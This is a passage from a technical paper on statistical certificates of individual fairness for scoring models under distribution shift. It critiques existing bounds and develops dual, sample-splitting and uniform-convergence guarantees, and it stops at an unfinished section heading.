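3. The scores of x′ and of everyone similar to x′ all lie in the certified range for radius δ + r around x. No two of them can differ by more than u(x, δ + r), so v(x′) ≤ u(x, δ + r).

Step 2 adds a shifting cost to a fair distance. This is valid if the fair distance between two people never exceeds the cost of shifting one to the other. Using the same metric for both satisfies this condition but is not necessary.

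Otherwise, the step can fail. Suppose that the fair distance is twice the difference in income, the shifting cost is the plain difference, and δ = 0.1. A shift of r = 0.2 can move an applicant from income 0.50 to 0.70, where similar people have incomes up to 0.75. The radius δ + r is 0.3 in fair distance, which covers only incomes from 0.35 to 0.65 and so excludes even the shifted applicant. If the fair distance can be up to L times the shifting cost, the correct radius is δ + Lr. Here L = 2, so the radius is 0.5, which covers incomes from 0.25 to 0.75.

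Wicker and colleagues write the shifting cost as a norm without specifying which one, and in an appendix they add the two distances as if both used the same metric. This causes no problem for the learned distance they adopt from Yurochkin and colleagues, because that distance ignores the sensitive directions and so never exceeds the straight-line distance. Their appendix also describes a weighted distance, which gives a weight of 10 to a feature whose correlation with the protected attribute is 0.1. A certifier who combined this weighted distance with an unweighted shifting cost would need the factor L.

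The choice of cost also changes the meaning of γ. Changing one person's 0/1 gender feature has a cost of 1 under a straight-line cost, which is ten times a budget of 0.1, but a cost of 0 under the learned fair distance.

Step 3 depends on using the full width of the score range. The distance from the person's own score to the farther end is enough for a local certificate, but it is not valid after a shift. Suppose an applicant scores 0.5 and the enlarged region contains scores from 0 to 1. The farther end is 0.5 away, but the shifted applicant could score 1 and resemble someone who scores 0, which is a violation of 1. Wicker and colleagues cover this case in an appendix by doubling the distance to the farther end.

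A more serious problem is that the upper bound is valid only at the global maximum, so stopping at any other set of radii can give a figure that is too low. Wicker and colleagues argue that a suitable gradient method will reach the maximum because each term increases with its radius and is therefore quasi-convex, meaning that between any two points it never exceeds the larger of its values at those points. But a sum of quasi-convex terms need not be quasi-convex. If two people's certificates each jump from 0 to 1 at a radius of 0.5, the total is 1 at the radii (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), but 2 at the midpoint (0.5, 0.5). Convergence results for quasi-convex functions also concern finding a minimum, whereas the certificate needs a maximum.

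In Wicker and colleagues' own convergence tests, the solver's answer was below the grid search's reference value in 6 of 15 comparisons, by up to 0.033 when typical values were about 0.3. They consider errors on the order of 0.01 acceptable. Such errors may be acceptable in an estimate, but a proved upper limit has to account for them.

### Replacing the budget with a price

Duality avoids the search for a global maximum. Instead of enforcing the budget, one charges a price κ for each unit of shifting cost and lets every person move as far as is worthwhile. Define

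h_κ(x) = max over r ≥ 0 of [u(x, δ + r) − κr^p].

Then for every κ ≥ 0,

R(P) ≤ κγ^p + E[h_κ(X)], where X follows P.

To prove the bound, we take any distribution in the ball and an optimal transport plan from P to it. Someone the plan moves a distance r from x has a violation of at most u(x, δ + r), which is at most h_κ(x) + κr^p by the definition of h_κ. The average of r^p over the population is at most γ^p, so the average violation is at most E[h_κ(X)] + κγ^p.

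The same argument works with Pₙ in place of P. A badly chosen κ makes the bound too high, never too low, so a solver that stops early still returns a valid certificate. The best κ is also easy to find, because the bound is a convex function of one number.

Computing h_κ for one person requires only a search over r. With p = 1, the penalty κr reaches 1 at r = 1/κ, so larger distances cannot increase the maximum. We can divide the range from 0 to 1/κ into 50 equal steps. Between neighboring grid points a < b, the bracket is at most u(x, δ + b) − κa. The largest of these 50 values is a proved upper bound on h_κ(x) that is at most 0.02 too high. This takes only 50 interval bounds per person.

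The best κ gives more than an upper bound if one can compute violations exactly. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, prove that

R(P) = min over κ ≥ 0 of {κγ^p + E[sup over y of (v(y) − κc(X, y)^p)]}.

Their theorem holds for any starting distribution P, not only an empirical one, and for any upper semicontinuous score, a class that includes every continuous score. Gao and Kleywegt independently published a very similar result a few days later. Yurochkin and colleagues use this formula, with the loss as the score, to train and audit models.

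For yes/no violations and p = 1, the expectation reduces to the average of max(0, 1 − κ × d), where d is the distance to the nearest violation. In the example with five people, the best value of κ is 5. The first term is 5 × 0.05 = 0.25. The five people contribute 0.75, 0.50, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.25. The total is 0.50, but the best set of shifts gave only 0.40.

### The restriction to equal weights

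Both figures are correct, but they are worst cases over different sets of distributions. Wicker and colleagues' shifting problem includes only distributions with n equally weighted points, one for each observed person. The full Wasserstein ball also contains distributions that split a person's weight between two places. In the example, the first two shifts leave 0.10 of the budget, which is enough to move half of the third person's weight, so the worst average becomes 2.5/5 = 0.50.

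The difference is largest for a tiny sample. Suppose there is one observed person, γ = 0.1 and p = 1, and violations of 1 occur only at distances of 0.5 or more. The equal-weight problem has the answer 0, because reaching a violation means moving the person at least 0.5, which is more than γ allows. The full ball allows 20% of the probability to move a distance of 0.5, which is an average distance of 0.1, so the worst average violation is 0.2. The duality formula gives the same value, because the minimum of 0.1κ + max(0, 1 − 0.5κ) is 0.2, at κ = 2.

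The restriction matters little in larger samples. Gao and Kleywegt prove that if a worst distribution exists, there is one that splits at most one observed person and moves everyone else whole. For yes/no violations, one can find it by first shifting the people who use the least budget, continuing until the budget runs out partway through someone's weight. Moving all of the split person's weight to whichever of the two places uses less budget restores equal weights. This stays within the budget and changes the average by at most 1/n, because only one person's score is affected. The same reasoning applies to the problem with enlarged radii.

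A certifier can therefore correct for the restriction by adding 1/n (0.001 for 1,000 people) to the global maximum. Listing each person K times reduces the correction to 1/(nK), and Gao and Kleywegt prove a bound that shrinks at the same rate for more general scores. The dual bound needs no correction because it already covers the full ball.

Wicker and colleagues' appendix gives two arguments that the restricted problem is equivalent to the original definition. The first covers only the case where the other distribution also consists of n equally weighted points. The second is meant to be general. It relies on the claim that the distances from each observed person to the farthest point the plan pairs with them must satisfy the budget. The one-person example contradicts this, because moving 20% of the probability by 0.5 gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.1, but the farthest point is 0.5 away.

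The proof has an inequality in the wrong direction. It shows that the Wasserstein distance is at most a total computed from the greatest distances, but it needs the Wasserstein distance to be at least that total. This reverse inequality can fail because a small amount of probability can move far even when the Wasserstein distance is small. The proof also pairs every new point with the nearest observed person, which may not be a valid transport plan. For example, if two people are at 0 and 1 and the new distribution puts everything at 0, that pairing gives a distance of 0. A valid plan has to move half of the probability a distance of 1, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.5 for p = 1.

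### What Lemma 1 establishes

Wicker and colleagues address sampling error in their Lemma 1, which concerns ε̄, the maximum of the problem with enlarged radii. According to the lemma, ε̄ is within τ of its "true expectation" with probability at least 1 − β if n reaches the sample size that Hoeffding's inequality gives for a plain average. But that inequality requires independent terms, and these terms are not independent, because each person's radius depends on what everyone else needs from the budget. Suppose that, in the five-person example, someone whom no shift can affect replaces the person who needs a shift of 0.10. The first person now uses 0.05, which leaves exactly the 0.20 that the third person needs. The third person's term rises from 0 to 1 even though nothing about that person has changed.

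McDiarmid's inequality fixes the argument because it applies to any function of n independent observations, as long as replacing one observation changes the function's value by at most a fixed amount. If that amount is 1/n, the probability that the function differs from its mean by τ or more is at most 2 exp(−2nτ²), the same bound as in Hoeffding's inequality.

Replacing one person in the sample changes the maximum by at most 1/n. Suppose the newcomer gets a radius of zero and everyone else keeps their best radius from the old sample. These radii are still within the budget. Only one term of the average has changed, and it lies between 0 and 1, so the average has fallen by at most 1/n. The new maximum is therefore at least the old one minus 1/n. The same argument with the samples swapped shows that it is also at most the old one plus 1/n.

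The sample size in Lemma 1 is therefore correct for the distance between ε̄ and its mean over repeated samples of n people. A regulator is interested in a different number, the worst case for the population.

### Why the sample figure is too low on average

Let R̄(P) be the smallest value of κγ^p + E[h_κ(X)] over all κ. This is the certified worst case for the population, and it is at least R(P). The certified worst case for the sample, R̄(Pₙ), replaces the expectation with the sample average of h_κ. Its mean over repeated samples is at most R̄(P).

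This happens because the certifier chooses the κ that gives the lowest bound for each sample. For a fixed κ, the sample average of h_κ has mean E[h_κ(X)] over repeated samples, but the average of the lowest values cannot exceed the lowest of the average values. In other words, for each κ the bound is linear in the distribution, and the minimum of linear functions is concave.

A more intuitive explanation is that each sample has its own budget γ, even if it contains few people worth shifting. In the population, the whole budget can go to the people for whom it does the most damage. In a sample, some of the budget goes unused if there are too few such people, and it runs out if there are too many.

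Suppose that half of the population can move into a violation of 1 at cost c, the other half never can, p = 1 and γ = c/2. The budget is exactly enough to shift the vulnerable half, so the true worst case is 0.5. In a sample of four, the budget pays for two people. If K of the four are vulnerable, the sample figure is min(K, 2)/4:

- 0 with probability 1/16, when K = 0;
- 0.25 with probability 4/16, when K = 1;
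- 0.50 with probability 11/16, when K is 2 or more.

The mean is 0.406. The sample figure is sometimes too low and never too high, so averaging many certificates from small samples would not remove the error. A larger sample does reduce it:

| People (n) | Mean sample figure | Shortfall from 0.5 | One-sided margin at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.406 | 0.094 | 0.612 |
| 20 | 0.456 | 0.044 | 0.274 |
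| 100 | 0.480 | 0.020 | 0.122 |
| 1,000 | 0.494 | 0.006 | 0.039 |

The last column is the margin from McDiarmid's inequality, which equals Hoeffding's one-sided error. In this example the shortfall is roughly a sixth of the margin at every sample size, too small to make a certificate badly misleading. However, adding the margin to the sample figure is only known to cover the mean of that figure, and the population value is higher than the mean.

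### A bound for the population

The bias arises because the same people determine both κ and the average. A certifier can avoid it by using separate data for each:

1. Divide the sample at random into two halves.
2. On the first half, find the κ that minimizes κγ^p plus the average of h_κ.
3. Keep this κ fixed and compute h_κ for each of the m people in the second half.
4. Report κγ^p + (average of h_κ over the second half) + √(ln(1/β) / (2m)).

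With probability at least 1 − β, the reported figure is an upper bound on R(P). The dual bound holds for any κ, including one chosen using the first half of the sample. Once κ is fixed, the values of h_κ in the second half are independent and lie between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies.

In the example where half the people are vulnerable, the first half of the sample gives either κ = 0 or κ = 1/c. If κ = 0, the bound without the margin is the share of vulnerable people in the second half of the sample, which averages 0.5. If κ = 1/c, the bound without the margin is exactly 0.5. So even with a sample of four, split into two pairs, this bound averages 0.5 instead of 0.406.

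Splitting a sample of 1,000 people into equal halves widens the margin from 0.039 to 0.055 at β = 0.05. An equal split is rarely the best choice, because κ is a single number and a rough estimate may be adequate. With 200 people to choose κ and 800 to evaluate the bound, the margin is 0.043. The certifier can also choose κ on the training data, since only the evaluation sample has to be new. All 1,000 held-out people are then available for the last two steps, and the margin returns to 0.039.

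Separate data also allow the use of sharper bounds for averages. If κγ^p = 0.030 and h_κ averages 0.002 over 1,000 new people, Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit of 0.071 on R(P), while Chernoff's bound gives 0.038. McDiarmid's inequality does not give a smaller margin when scores are small, because it uses only the largest possible effect of replacing a person.

Maity, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference for Individual Fairness*, also fix the penalty on distance before looking at the audit data. Their test compares the model's loss before and after shifting each person. Because the penalty is fixed, each person's search is separate from everyone else's, and the result is an average of independent terms. They shift people by following the gradient for a set time and acknowledge that this may not find the worst shift, so the test may miss some unfairness. The same shortcut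 would be unsound for a certificate, because every h_κ(x) has to be a proved upper bound.

### Using the whole sample

A certifier who has no separate data for choosing κ can still use the full sample to get a limit for the population. For yes/no violations, the worst case depends only on the distribution of the transport cost of reaching a violation. For β up to 0.5, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality implies that, with probability at least 1 − β, the population share of people at or below a given cost exceeds the sample share by no more than √(ln(1/β) / (2n)) at all cost levels simultaneously.

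The quantity max(0, 1 − κ × cost^p) stays between 0 and 1 and never rises as the cost increases. Its population average therefore exceeds its sample average by at most the same margin for every κ, including the κ that the certifier chose on the sample. So for yes/no violations, adding the one-sided margin to the sample's dual bound is enough, despite the bias.

Certificates between 0 and 1 require one more step. For any threshold t, whether h_κ(x) exceeds t is a yes/no score, and raising κ can only change it from yes to no. The previous argument applies to each threshold, and h_κ(x) is the average of these scores over all t from 0 to 1. Averaging over thresholds can increase the failure probability, but for the values of β that certifiers use, it does so by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. The margin

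√((1 + ln(1/β)) / (2n))

compensates for this. For 1,000 people and β = 0.05 it is 0.045, which is better than an equal split but not as good as choosing κ on the training data.

This result also shows how far Lemma 1 is from holding for the population. Suppose a certifier uses the lemma's sample size and takes the dual bound as the sample figure. The probability that this figure is more than τ above R̄(P) is at most β/2, and the probability that it is more than τ below is at most e × β/2. These add up to less than 2β. With a nominal failure probability of 5%, the actual probability could be as high as 9.3%. The equal-weight version can be lower by a further 1/n.

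Yurochkin and colleagues published an earlier comparison of the sample and population worst cases, for a model's expected loss. Their result is more general in two respects, because it covers a whole class of models at once and allows for errors in the fair distance. It is also much weaker. Even for one fixed model, the bound includes the term

48LD² / (γ√n),

where D is the greatest distance between two inputs and L limits how fast the loss can change with the fair distance. With L = D = 1, γ = 0.1 and 1,000 people, this term is about 15, on a scale where the loss itself is at most 1. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 92 million people.

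The fair-distance term in their bound is informative at any sample size. If the squared distance is wrong by up to η, the bound grows by Lη/γ when D = 1. With L = 1 and γ = 0.1, an error of 0.01 in the squared distance adds 0.1 to the bound, and a larger certification sample does not reduce this.

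## Theory: trained models and violations between pairs

The bounds so far assume that the model was chosen without using the sample. A bank with only one data set may want to certify its model on the same records it was trained on. Hoeffding's inequality does not cover this case, and the error can be very large.

### A model that is fair only near its training data

Suppose applicants have ten features besides gender, each spread evenly and independently between 0 and 1. The fair distance between two applicants is the largest difference in any of the ten features, and δ = 0.1. A bank trains a model on 1,000 applicants. The model gives a score of 0.5 to anyone within 0.1 of a training applicant. It gives all other men a score of 1 and all other women a score of 0.

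Everyone similar to a training applicant gets the same score as that applicant, so all 1,000 violations are 0. With exact local certificates, Hoeffding's one-sided upper limit on the population's average violation would be 0.039. But an applicant who is more than 0.2 from every training applicant has a violation of 1, because a similar person of the other gender gets the opposite score. At most 0.4¹⁰ of the population, or about 0.01%, lies within 0.2 of any one training applicant. At most 10.5% therefore lies within 0.2 of at least one of the 1,000, so the true average violation is at least 0.895.

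For any fixed model, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that few samples are badly misleading. But different models have different misleading samples, and training optimizes the model's performance on the observed sample. Each local certificate then depends on a model trained on all 1,000 people, so the certificates are no longer independent and the proof fails.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such an extreme model, but milder versions occur. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, trained networks on COMPAS, a data set of criminal defendants, and measured the gap between the average predictions for men and women. They compared ordinary training with three methods that penalize this gap. In all four cases the gap was smaller on the training data than on new data, especially with few training records. Some of the penalties increased this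 difference, in certain cases doubling it. The experiment concerns group fairness, but a penalty on individual violations could overfit in the same way.

### Held-out people, or a bound for every model at once

The simplest remedy is to certify the model on people who were not used in training. In the example, each held-out applicant has at least an 89.5% chance of revealing the model's unfairness. However, data from these people cannot be used to improve the model. This check is also possible only after training, so a bank cannot use it to predict whether fairness imposed on the training data will extend to other people.

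The alternative is a uniform convergence bound, which limits the sampling error of every model in a class simultaneously. It therefore covers whichever model training selects. The price depends on how flexible the class is, and a common measure of flexibility is Rademacher complexity. For a class F of functions and a sample of n people, it is

R̂ₙ(F) = E[max over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ)],

where each σᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. In words, we flip a coin for each person, find the function in the class that best matches the flips, and average its score over many rounds of flipping. The average of R̂ₙ(F) over samples is written Rₙ(F).

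Rothblum and Yona use a standard theorem about this quantity. If the functions take values between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − β, every f in F satisfies

|population average of f − sample average of f| ≤ 2Rₙ(F) + √(ln(2/β) / (2n)).

When F contains a single function, the positive and negative signs cancel on average, so the complexity is 0 and the theorem reduces to Hoeffding's bound. At the other extreme, F can produce every pattern of zeros and ones on the sample. The best function is then 1 wherever the coin gave +1 and 0 elsewhere, so the complexity is 1/2 and the bound exceeds 1. A class that contains models like the one above comes close to this extreme.

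Many useful classes have a complexity of about r/√n for some constant r. With n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, the bound is 0.106 for r = 1 and 0.68 for r = 10, compared with 0.043 for a held-out sample of the same size.

For a certificate, F has to contain the functions that assign each person a local certificate, rather than the models' scores. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2018) makes the corresponding point about classifiers under attack. Their generalization depends on the complexity of the worst-case losses, which can be high even when the models are simple.

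Yurochkin and colleagues also use a uniform bound to compare the worst cases for the sample and the population. Besides the terms discussed earlier, the bound includes 48C/√n, where C measures how many functions it takes to approximate every loss in the class. Even with C = 1, this term is about 1.5 for 1,000 people, and reducing it to 0.05 requires about 920,000 people.

Some newer bounds depend on how strongly the trained model reflects its sample instead of on the whole class. Laakom and colleagues limit the average difference between the group gap on new data and on training data by

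√((n/2) × (1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2))² × I),

where n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two groups and I, the mutual information, measures how much the model reveals about the training records. With two groups of 500 and I = 1, the bound is 0.089. With groups of 20 and 980 it is 1.04, which is useless. It also limits an average over repeated training runs, so it does not certify any one model. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion: a group gap carries over if the model depends only weakly on the sample and neither group is too small. It adds that limiting what the model reveals about group membership is not enough, because the model can still overfit the other features.

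*PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* (2026) builds a bound into training, so that the trained model comes with its own guarantees of accuracy and group fairness. A comparable method for individual fairness would need a bound on the local certificates.

### Approximate fairness between pairs

Rothblum and Yona proved a uniform bound for individual fairness in its original form, which compares two people. They point out that a classifier that is perfectly fair on a sample may not be perfectly fair on the population, because it can mistreat a small group that the sample misses.

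They also show that requiring perfect fairness can make learning computationally infeasible. In their construction, a simple linear classifier predicts every label correctly. Under one fair distance, all people are far apart and this classifier is perfectly fair. Under another, each person has a hidden counterpart with the opposite label at distance zero. A fair classifier must then treat the two identically, which makes it wrong half the time on average. The construction uses cryptography to hide the counterparts, so no efficient algorithm can tell the two distances apart if one-way functions exist. An efficient learner that guarantees perfect fairness can therefore do little better than guessing, even when the accurate classifier is perfectly fair.

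Their relaxed definition tolerates some unfair pairs. A classifier h is (α, γ)-approximately metric-fair if two people x and x′, drawn independently from the population, satisfy

Pr(|h(x) − h(x′)| > d(x, x′) + γ) ≤ α.

Here γ is a tolerance on the difference in scores, unrelated to the Wasserstein radius, and α is the largest share of pairs that may be unfair. If two applicants are 0.05 apart and γ = 0.02, the pair is unfair when their approval probabilities differ by more than 0.07. With α = 0.01, at most 1% of random pairs may be unfair.

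This version does carry over. Let the class of classifiers have Rademacher complexity r/√n. Rothblum and Yona prove that a sample size of order

r² ln(1/β) / (ε_α² ε_γ²)

is enough for the following to hold with probability at least 1 − β, for all classifiers in the class at once: if a classifier is (α, γ)-fair on the sample, it is (α + ε_α, γ + ε_γ)-fair in the population. The symbols have these meanings:

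- r describes the flexibility of the class;
- β is the failure probability, which Rothblum and Yona write as δ;
- ε_α is the increase in the permitted share of unfair pairs;
- ε_γ is the increase in the tolerance on scores.

Rothblum and Yona need the second increase for their proof because the test for an unfair pair is all-or-nothing. A tiny change in a score can turn a fair pair into an unfair one, so limiting the flexibility of the scores does not directly limit that of the test results. They replace the test's jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp of slope G and width 1/G, and this width becomes ε_γ. A steeper ramp is closer to the real test but raises the complexity by a factor of G.

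If both increases equal ε, the sample size is of order 1/ε⁴, so halving ε requires 16 times as many people. The constants are also large, so with ε_α = ε_γ = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the detailed theorem requires about 63 million people even if the class has no complexity. The theorem justifies training on a sample in principle, but it is too weak to certify a model on a data set of ordinary size.

Balashankar and Lees (2019), in *Fairness Sample Complexity and the Case for Human Intervention*, tried to apply the result to linear models on census and credit data. They could only rank groups by how much data each needs, because they worked from the order of magnitude alone. In the Adult data, Black men ranked highest but had only 2,616 records, compared with 19,174 for white men. The German Credit data contained no single women. The theorem shows only that the sample size is sufficient, though Balashankar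 and Lees call it a lower bound on the data required. Their complexity estimate for the whole Adult data set, 0.561, also pushes the general uniform bound above 1.

The 1/ε⁴ rate can be reached without knowing the fair distance. In Bechavod, Jung and Wu (2020), *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning*, an auditor looks at a few people in each round and points out one unfairly treated pair, if there is one. The learner then updates the model. After T rounds with randomly drawn people, the average of the deployed models is approximately fair, with errors of order 1/T^(1/4). Bechavod and colleagues derive this result from a limit on the learner's total number of mistakes. They cannot use uniform convergence, because the auditor judges only the models that the learner deploys, and each of these depends on earlier feedback.

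Approximate fairness only guarantees protection for most people. Rothblum and Yona show that if α = 0.01, at most 10% of people can be in unfair pairs with more than 10% of the population. A small group may have no protection. If it makes up 0.5% of the population, the model can treat every member unfairly relative to everyone outside the group, because such pairs are only 0.995% of all pairs, which is less than the 1% that α allows.

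### Matched pairs

A certifier with a held-out sample and a finished model does not need a uniform bound, but one unusual person can change the results for many pairs at once. A sample of 1,000 people contains 499,500 pairs, and each person belongs to 999 of them.

Treating the pairs as independent would give a two-sided margin of 0.0019 at β = 0.05, which is far too small. Suppose everyone is similar, and the model approves a fixed, randomly chosen 10% of people and refuses the rest. Then 18% of pairs are unfair. Because the share of approved people varies between samples, the estimate from all 499,500 pairs has a standard deviation of about 0.015, eight times that margin.

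Rothblum and Yona restore independence by matching the people into separate pairs, so that nobody appears twice. The matching must not depend on the people's features or scores. With n people there are n/2 pairs, and Hoeffding's inequality gives

τ = √(ln(2/β) / n).

For 1,000 people and β = 0.05, the margin is about 0.061. A margin of 0.1 takes 370 held-out people, compared with the 63 million that the uniform theorem requires.

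Matching seems wasteful because it ignores almost all the pairs. In fact, a certifier can average over all pairs and keep the same margin. Pitcan (2017), in *Concentration Inequalities for U-Statistics*, sets out Hoeffding's argument:

1. The average over all pairs equals the average of the matched-pair estimates over every possible matching.
2. Each matched-pair estimate uses n/2 independent pairs, so the exponential moment in Hoeffding's proof has the usual limit.
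3. The exponential function is convex, so averaging the estimates cannot increase this moment.

*Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* states the same inequality. McDiarmid's inequality also applies, but its margin is 0.086 because replacing one person can change the all-pairs average by up to 2/n. The all-pairs estimate is often more accurate than the matched one, although Hoeffding's margin does not reflect this.

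If a human has to judge whether each pair is similar, checking every pair takes too much work. Pitcan gives a bound for pairs drawn at random from the sample. For 5,000 such pairs from 1,000 people, the margin is 0.087. The certifier gets a better guarantee from 500 matched pairs, which take a tenth of the work to judge.

### When similar pairs are rare

These margins apply to the unfair share of all pairs, but most pairs consist of dissimilar people, for whom individual fairness requires little. Suppose one in a thousand random pairs is similar. Then 500 matched pairs contain 0.5 similar pairs on average and have a 61% chance of containing none. A model that treats every similar pair unfairly could have an unfair share of only 0.001, far below the margin of 0.061. Pitcan also gives a bound for scores with a known variance. This bound reduces the margin to about 0.009 here, which is still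 nine times the share of similar pairs.

The claim that at most 10% of similar pairs are unfair would be useful, but it requires the unfair share of all pairs to be at most 0.0001. Even if the certifier finds no unfair pairs, it needs about 30,000 matched pairs, or 60,000 people, to bring the exact limit for yes/no scores down to 0.0001.

Similar pairs can be much rarer than one in a thousand. With the ten features in the first example, two random applicants are within 0.1 of each other with probability 0.19¹⁰, or about one in 16 million. A sample of 1,000 applicants has 499,500 pairs, but on average only 0.03 of them are similar, so using every pair hardly helps.

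A local certificate avoids this shortage because it covers everyone within δ of a person, including people outside the sample. If everyone in the population has a violation of at least 0.5, all 1,000 local certificates are at least 0.5 and the problem is obvious. Yurochkin and colleagues similarly note that the search in their audit can move people into regions where the audit data contain nobody.

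Local certificates also bound the share of unfair pairs. If at most a share p of the population has a violation above ε, then at most a share p of random pairs are within δ of each other and differ in score by more than ε. The reverse is not true, since unfair pairs may be rare only because similar pairs are rare.

For the search, the certifier must be able to analyze the model on people who are not on record, while a test on pairs needs only the scores of recorded people. Some of the neighbors the search considers may be people who could not exist, so a high violation does not always mean that a real applicant would be treated unfairly.

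### Fairness across many tasks

Kearns, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2019), in *Average Individual Fairness*, avoid both pairs and the fair distance by looking at many decisions about each person. A student may apply to many schools, for example, and a website may show the same user many advertisements. Their definition assumes a distribution of people and a distribution of classification tasks. Let e(x) be the probability that the system makes an error about person x on a random task. The system is fair if there is a common rate c such that

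Pr(|e(x) − c| > a) ≤ b,

where the probability is over people. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.01, at least 99% of people must have an error rate within 0.05 of c.

The data now have two sources of sampling error, because both the n people and the m tasks are samples. Kearns and colleagues prove that fairness carries over to new people and new tasks together. Their algorithm brings everyone in the sample within 3a of a common rate on the observed tasks. In the population, all but a share 2b of people are within 6a on the full distribution of tasks. Apart from logarithmic factors, the required numbers are of order

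n: mD / (a²b²), and m: 1 / (ν⁴a⁴).

D is the VC dimension, the largest number of people whom the class of classifiers can label in every possible way, and ν is the precision of the algorithm's solution. The required number of people grows with the number of tasks because the algorithm learns a classifier for each task. The required number of tasks grows only logarithmically with the number of people, so a large enough data set can satisfy both requirements.

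With a = ν = 0.1, the second formula requires 100 million tasks. Kearns and colleagues tested the method with 200 US neighborhoods as the people and 50 census variables as the tasks. They acknowledge that their guarantees are vacuous at this size. On 200 new neighborhoods and 25 new tasks, error and unfairness were higher than in training, but the trade-off between them was similar. Fairness can therefore carry over to new people and tasks much better than the theory guarantees, but one small experiment does not show how often it will.

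### Updates after an audit

A bank may replace its model soon after an audit. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, study this problem for one measure of group fairness, the difference in approval rates between two groups. The model's owner gives the auditor a sample labeled by the current model and announces a class of possible replacements. The auditor then estimates the current difference and looks for either one replacement that preserves it (a weak audit) or all of them (a strong audit).

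For a finite class of K models, a weak audit with error ε needs a sample of order (18/ε²) ln(8K/β). Taking the constants at face value, this is about 86,000 people for 1,000 models and ε = β = 0.05. For infinite classes, Ajarra and Basu define a dimension that counts only labelings that differ in how they treat the two groups, and show that the required sample grows with it. They also conclude that no finite sample is enough if the class has infinite VC dimension. For example, an owner who may switch to any model can choose one that behaves well only on the audited people.

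In their experiments, Ajarra and Basu replaced a logistic regression with neural networks or random forests. With 1,000 labeled people, the estimated difference was off by 0.023 on COMPAS and 0.008 on a data set of student performance. Both errors exceed the 0.005 tolerance that they say their method stays within.

None of this applies directly to individual fairness. An update can preserve both groups' approval rates while creating large individual violations. Keeping the observed people's scores unchanged does not prevent such violations either, because their neighbors' scores may change.

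A certificate issued before an update therefore applies only to the old model, unless it covers a whole class of models or the certifier can bound how much the update changes the scores. If no possible person's score changes by more than η, the difference between any two scores changes by at most 2η. An upper bound of 0.06 on the average violation then becomes 0.10 for η = 0.02. The bound η has to hold for everyone within δ of anyone in the population, so comparing the two models on the observed people does not establish it.

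Otherwise, the certifier has to compute new certificates. The certifier can reuse the old sample if the bank developed the update without using that sample or the earlier results. To cover several such versions together, the certifier has to divide β among them, as it does for several planned checks. If the bank used the individual certificates to decide what to change, the sample has become training data and the certifier needs new people.

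## Theory: a Wasserstein ball large enough to contain the population

A certifier can also account for sampling error by making γ large enough that the Wasserstein ball around Pₙ contains P with probability at least 1 − β, instead of adding a margin to the result. When the ball contains P, the worst average violation over the ball is at least the average violation under P.

Whether P lies in the ball depends only on who is in the sample, so the guarantee holds for every model at once, including a model trained on the same people. Hoeffding's inequality does not give such a guarantee. The disadvantage is that the ball must be large.

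### How large the ball has to be

Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, proved how fast Pₙ approaches P. For p = 1 and bounded features, the expected distance is of order 1/√n with one feature and at most of order n^(−1/d) with d ≥ 3 features. They also showed that much larger distances are unlikely. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, turned this result into a rule for the radius. For d ≠ 2 and a large enough sample, the ball contains P with probability at least 1 − β if

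γ = (ln(c₁/β) / (c₂n))^(1/max(d, 2)),

where c₁ and c₂ depend on d and on how heavy the tails of P are. Ignoring these constants and β, the radius shrinks as follows:

| Features (d) | n = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

With ten features, halving the radius requires 1,024 times as many people, whereas halving the error of an ordinary average requires only four times as many.

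The rate is slow because there is empty space between the observed people. Fournier and Guillin divide a cube of possible inputs into n smaller cubes and note that a sample of n people leaves many of the smaller cubes empty. The population's probability mass in an empty cube must be moved at least as far as the nearest observed person.

We can calculate a minimum radius for the earlier example, in which ten features are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and distance is the largest difference in any feature. With 1,000 observed applicants, the share of the population within distance r of one of them is at most 1,000 × (2r)¹⁰. The average distance from a random person to the nearest observed applicant is therefore at least 0.228, and so is the Wasserstein distance between P and Pₙ. With a million applicants, this lower bound is still 0.114, and reducing it to 0.05 would take about four billion.

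A ball this large exposes the model that was fair only near its training data. Nearly every observed applicant can move far enough to reach a violation of 1, so the certificate is about 1. But a much fairer model can also get a poor certificate. If its violation changes by at most L per unit of distance, the worst case can exceed the sample average by up to Lγ. For L = 1, Lγ is at least 0.228, whereas the Hoeffding margin for 1,000 held-out people is 0.039.

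The exponent p also matters. Suppose the population is half men and half women, who differ only in gender, and the distance between a man and a woman is 1. In a sample of 1,000, the share of women differs from one half by about 0.013 on average. For p = 1, the Wasserstein distance between the sample and the population is also 0.013, but for p = 2 it is the square root of that, about 0.11.

Real data can need a smaller radius than the evenly spread example. Fournier and Guillin note that convergence can be much faster for irregular distributions, such as one concentrated on a few points. But a certifier would have to prove that the population has such a structure before using the smaller radius.

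The constants c₁ and c₂ are another obstacle. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn say that they can be worked out from the original proof, but that the resulting ball is larger than necessary. They recommend choosing the radius by bootstrapping or cross-validation instead. This is reasonable for training a model, but it does not prove that the ball contains P, so a certificate cannot rely on it. *Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance* (Fournier, 2022) later gave explicit bounds on the expected distance.

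### Bounding the worst case without containing P

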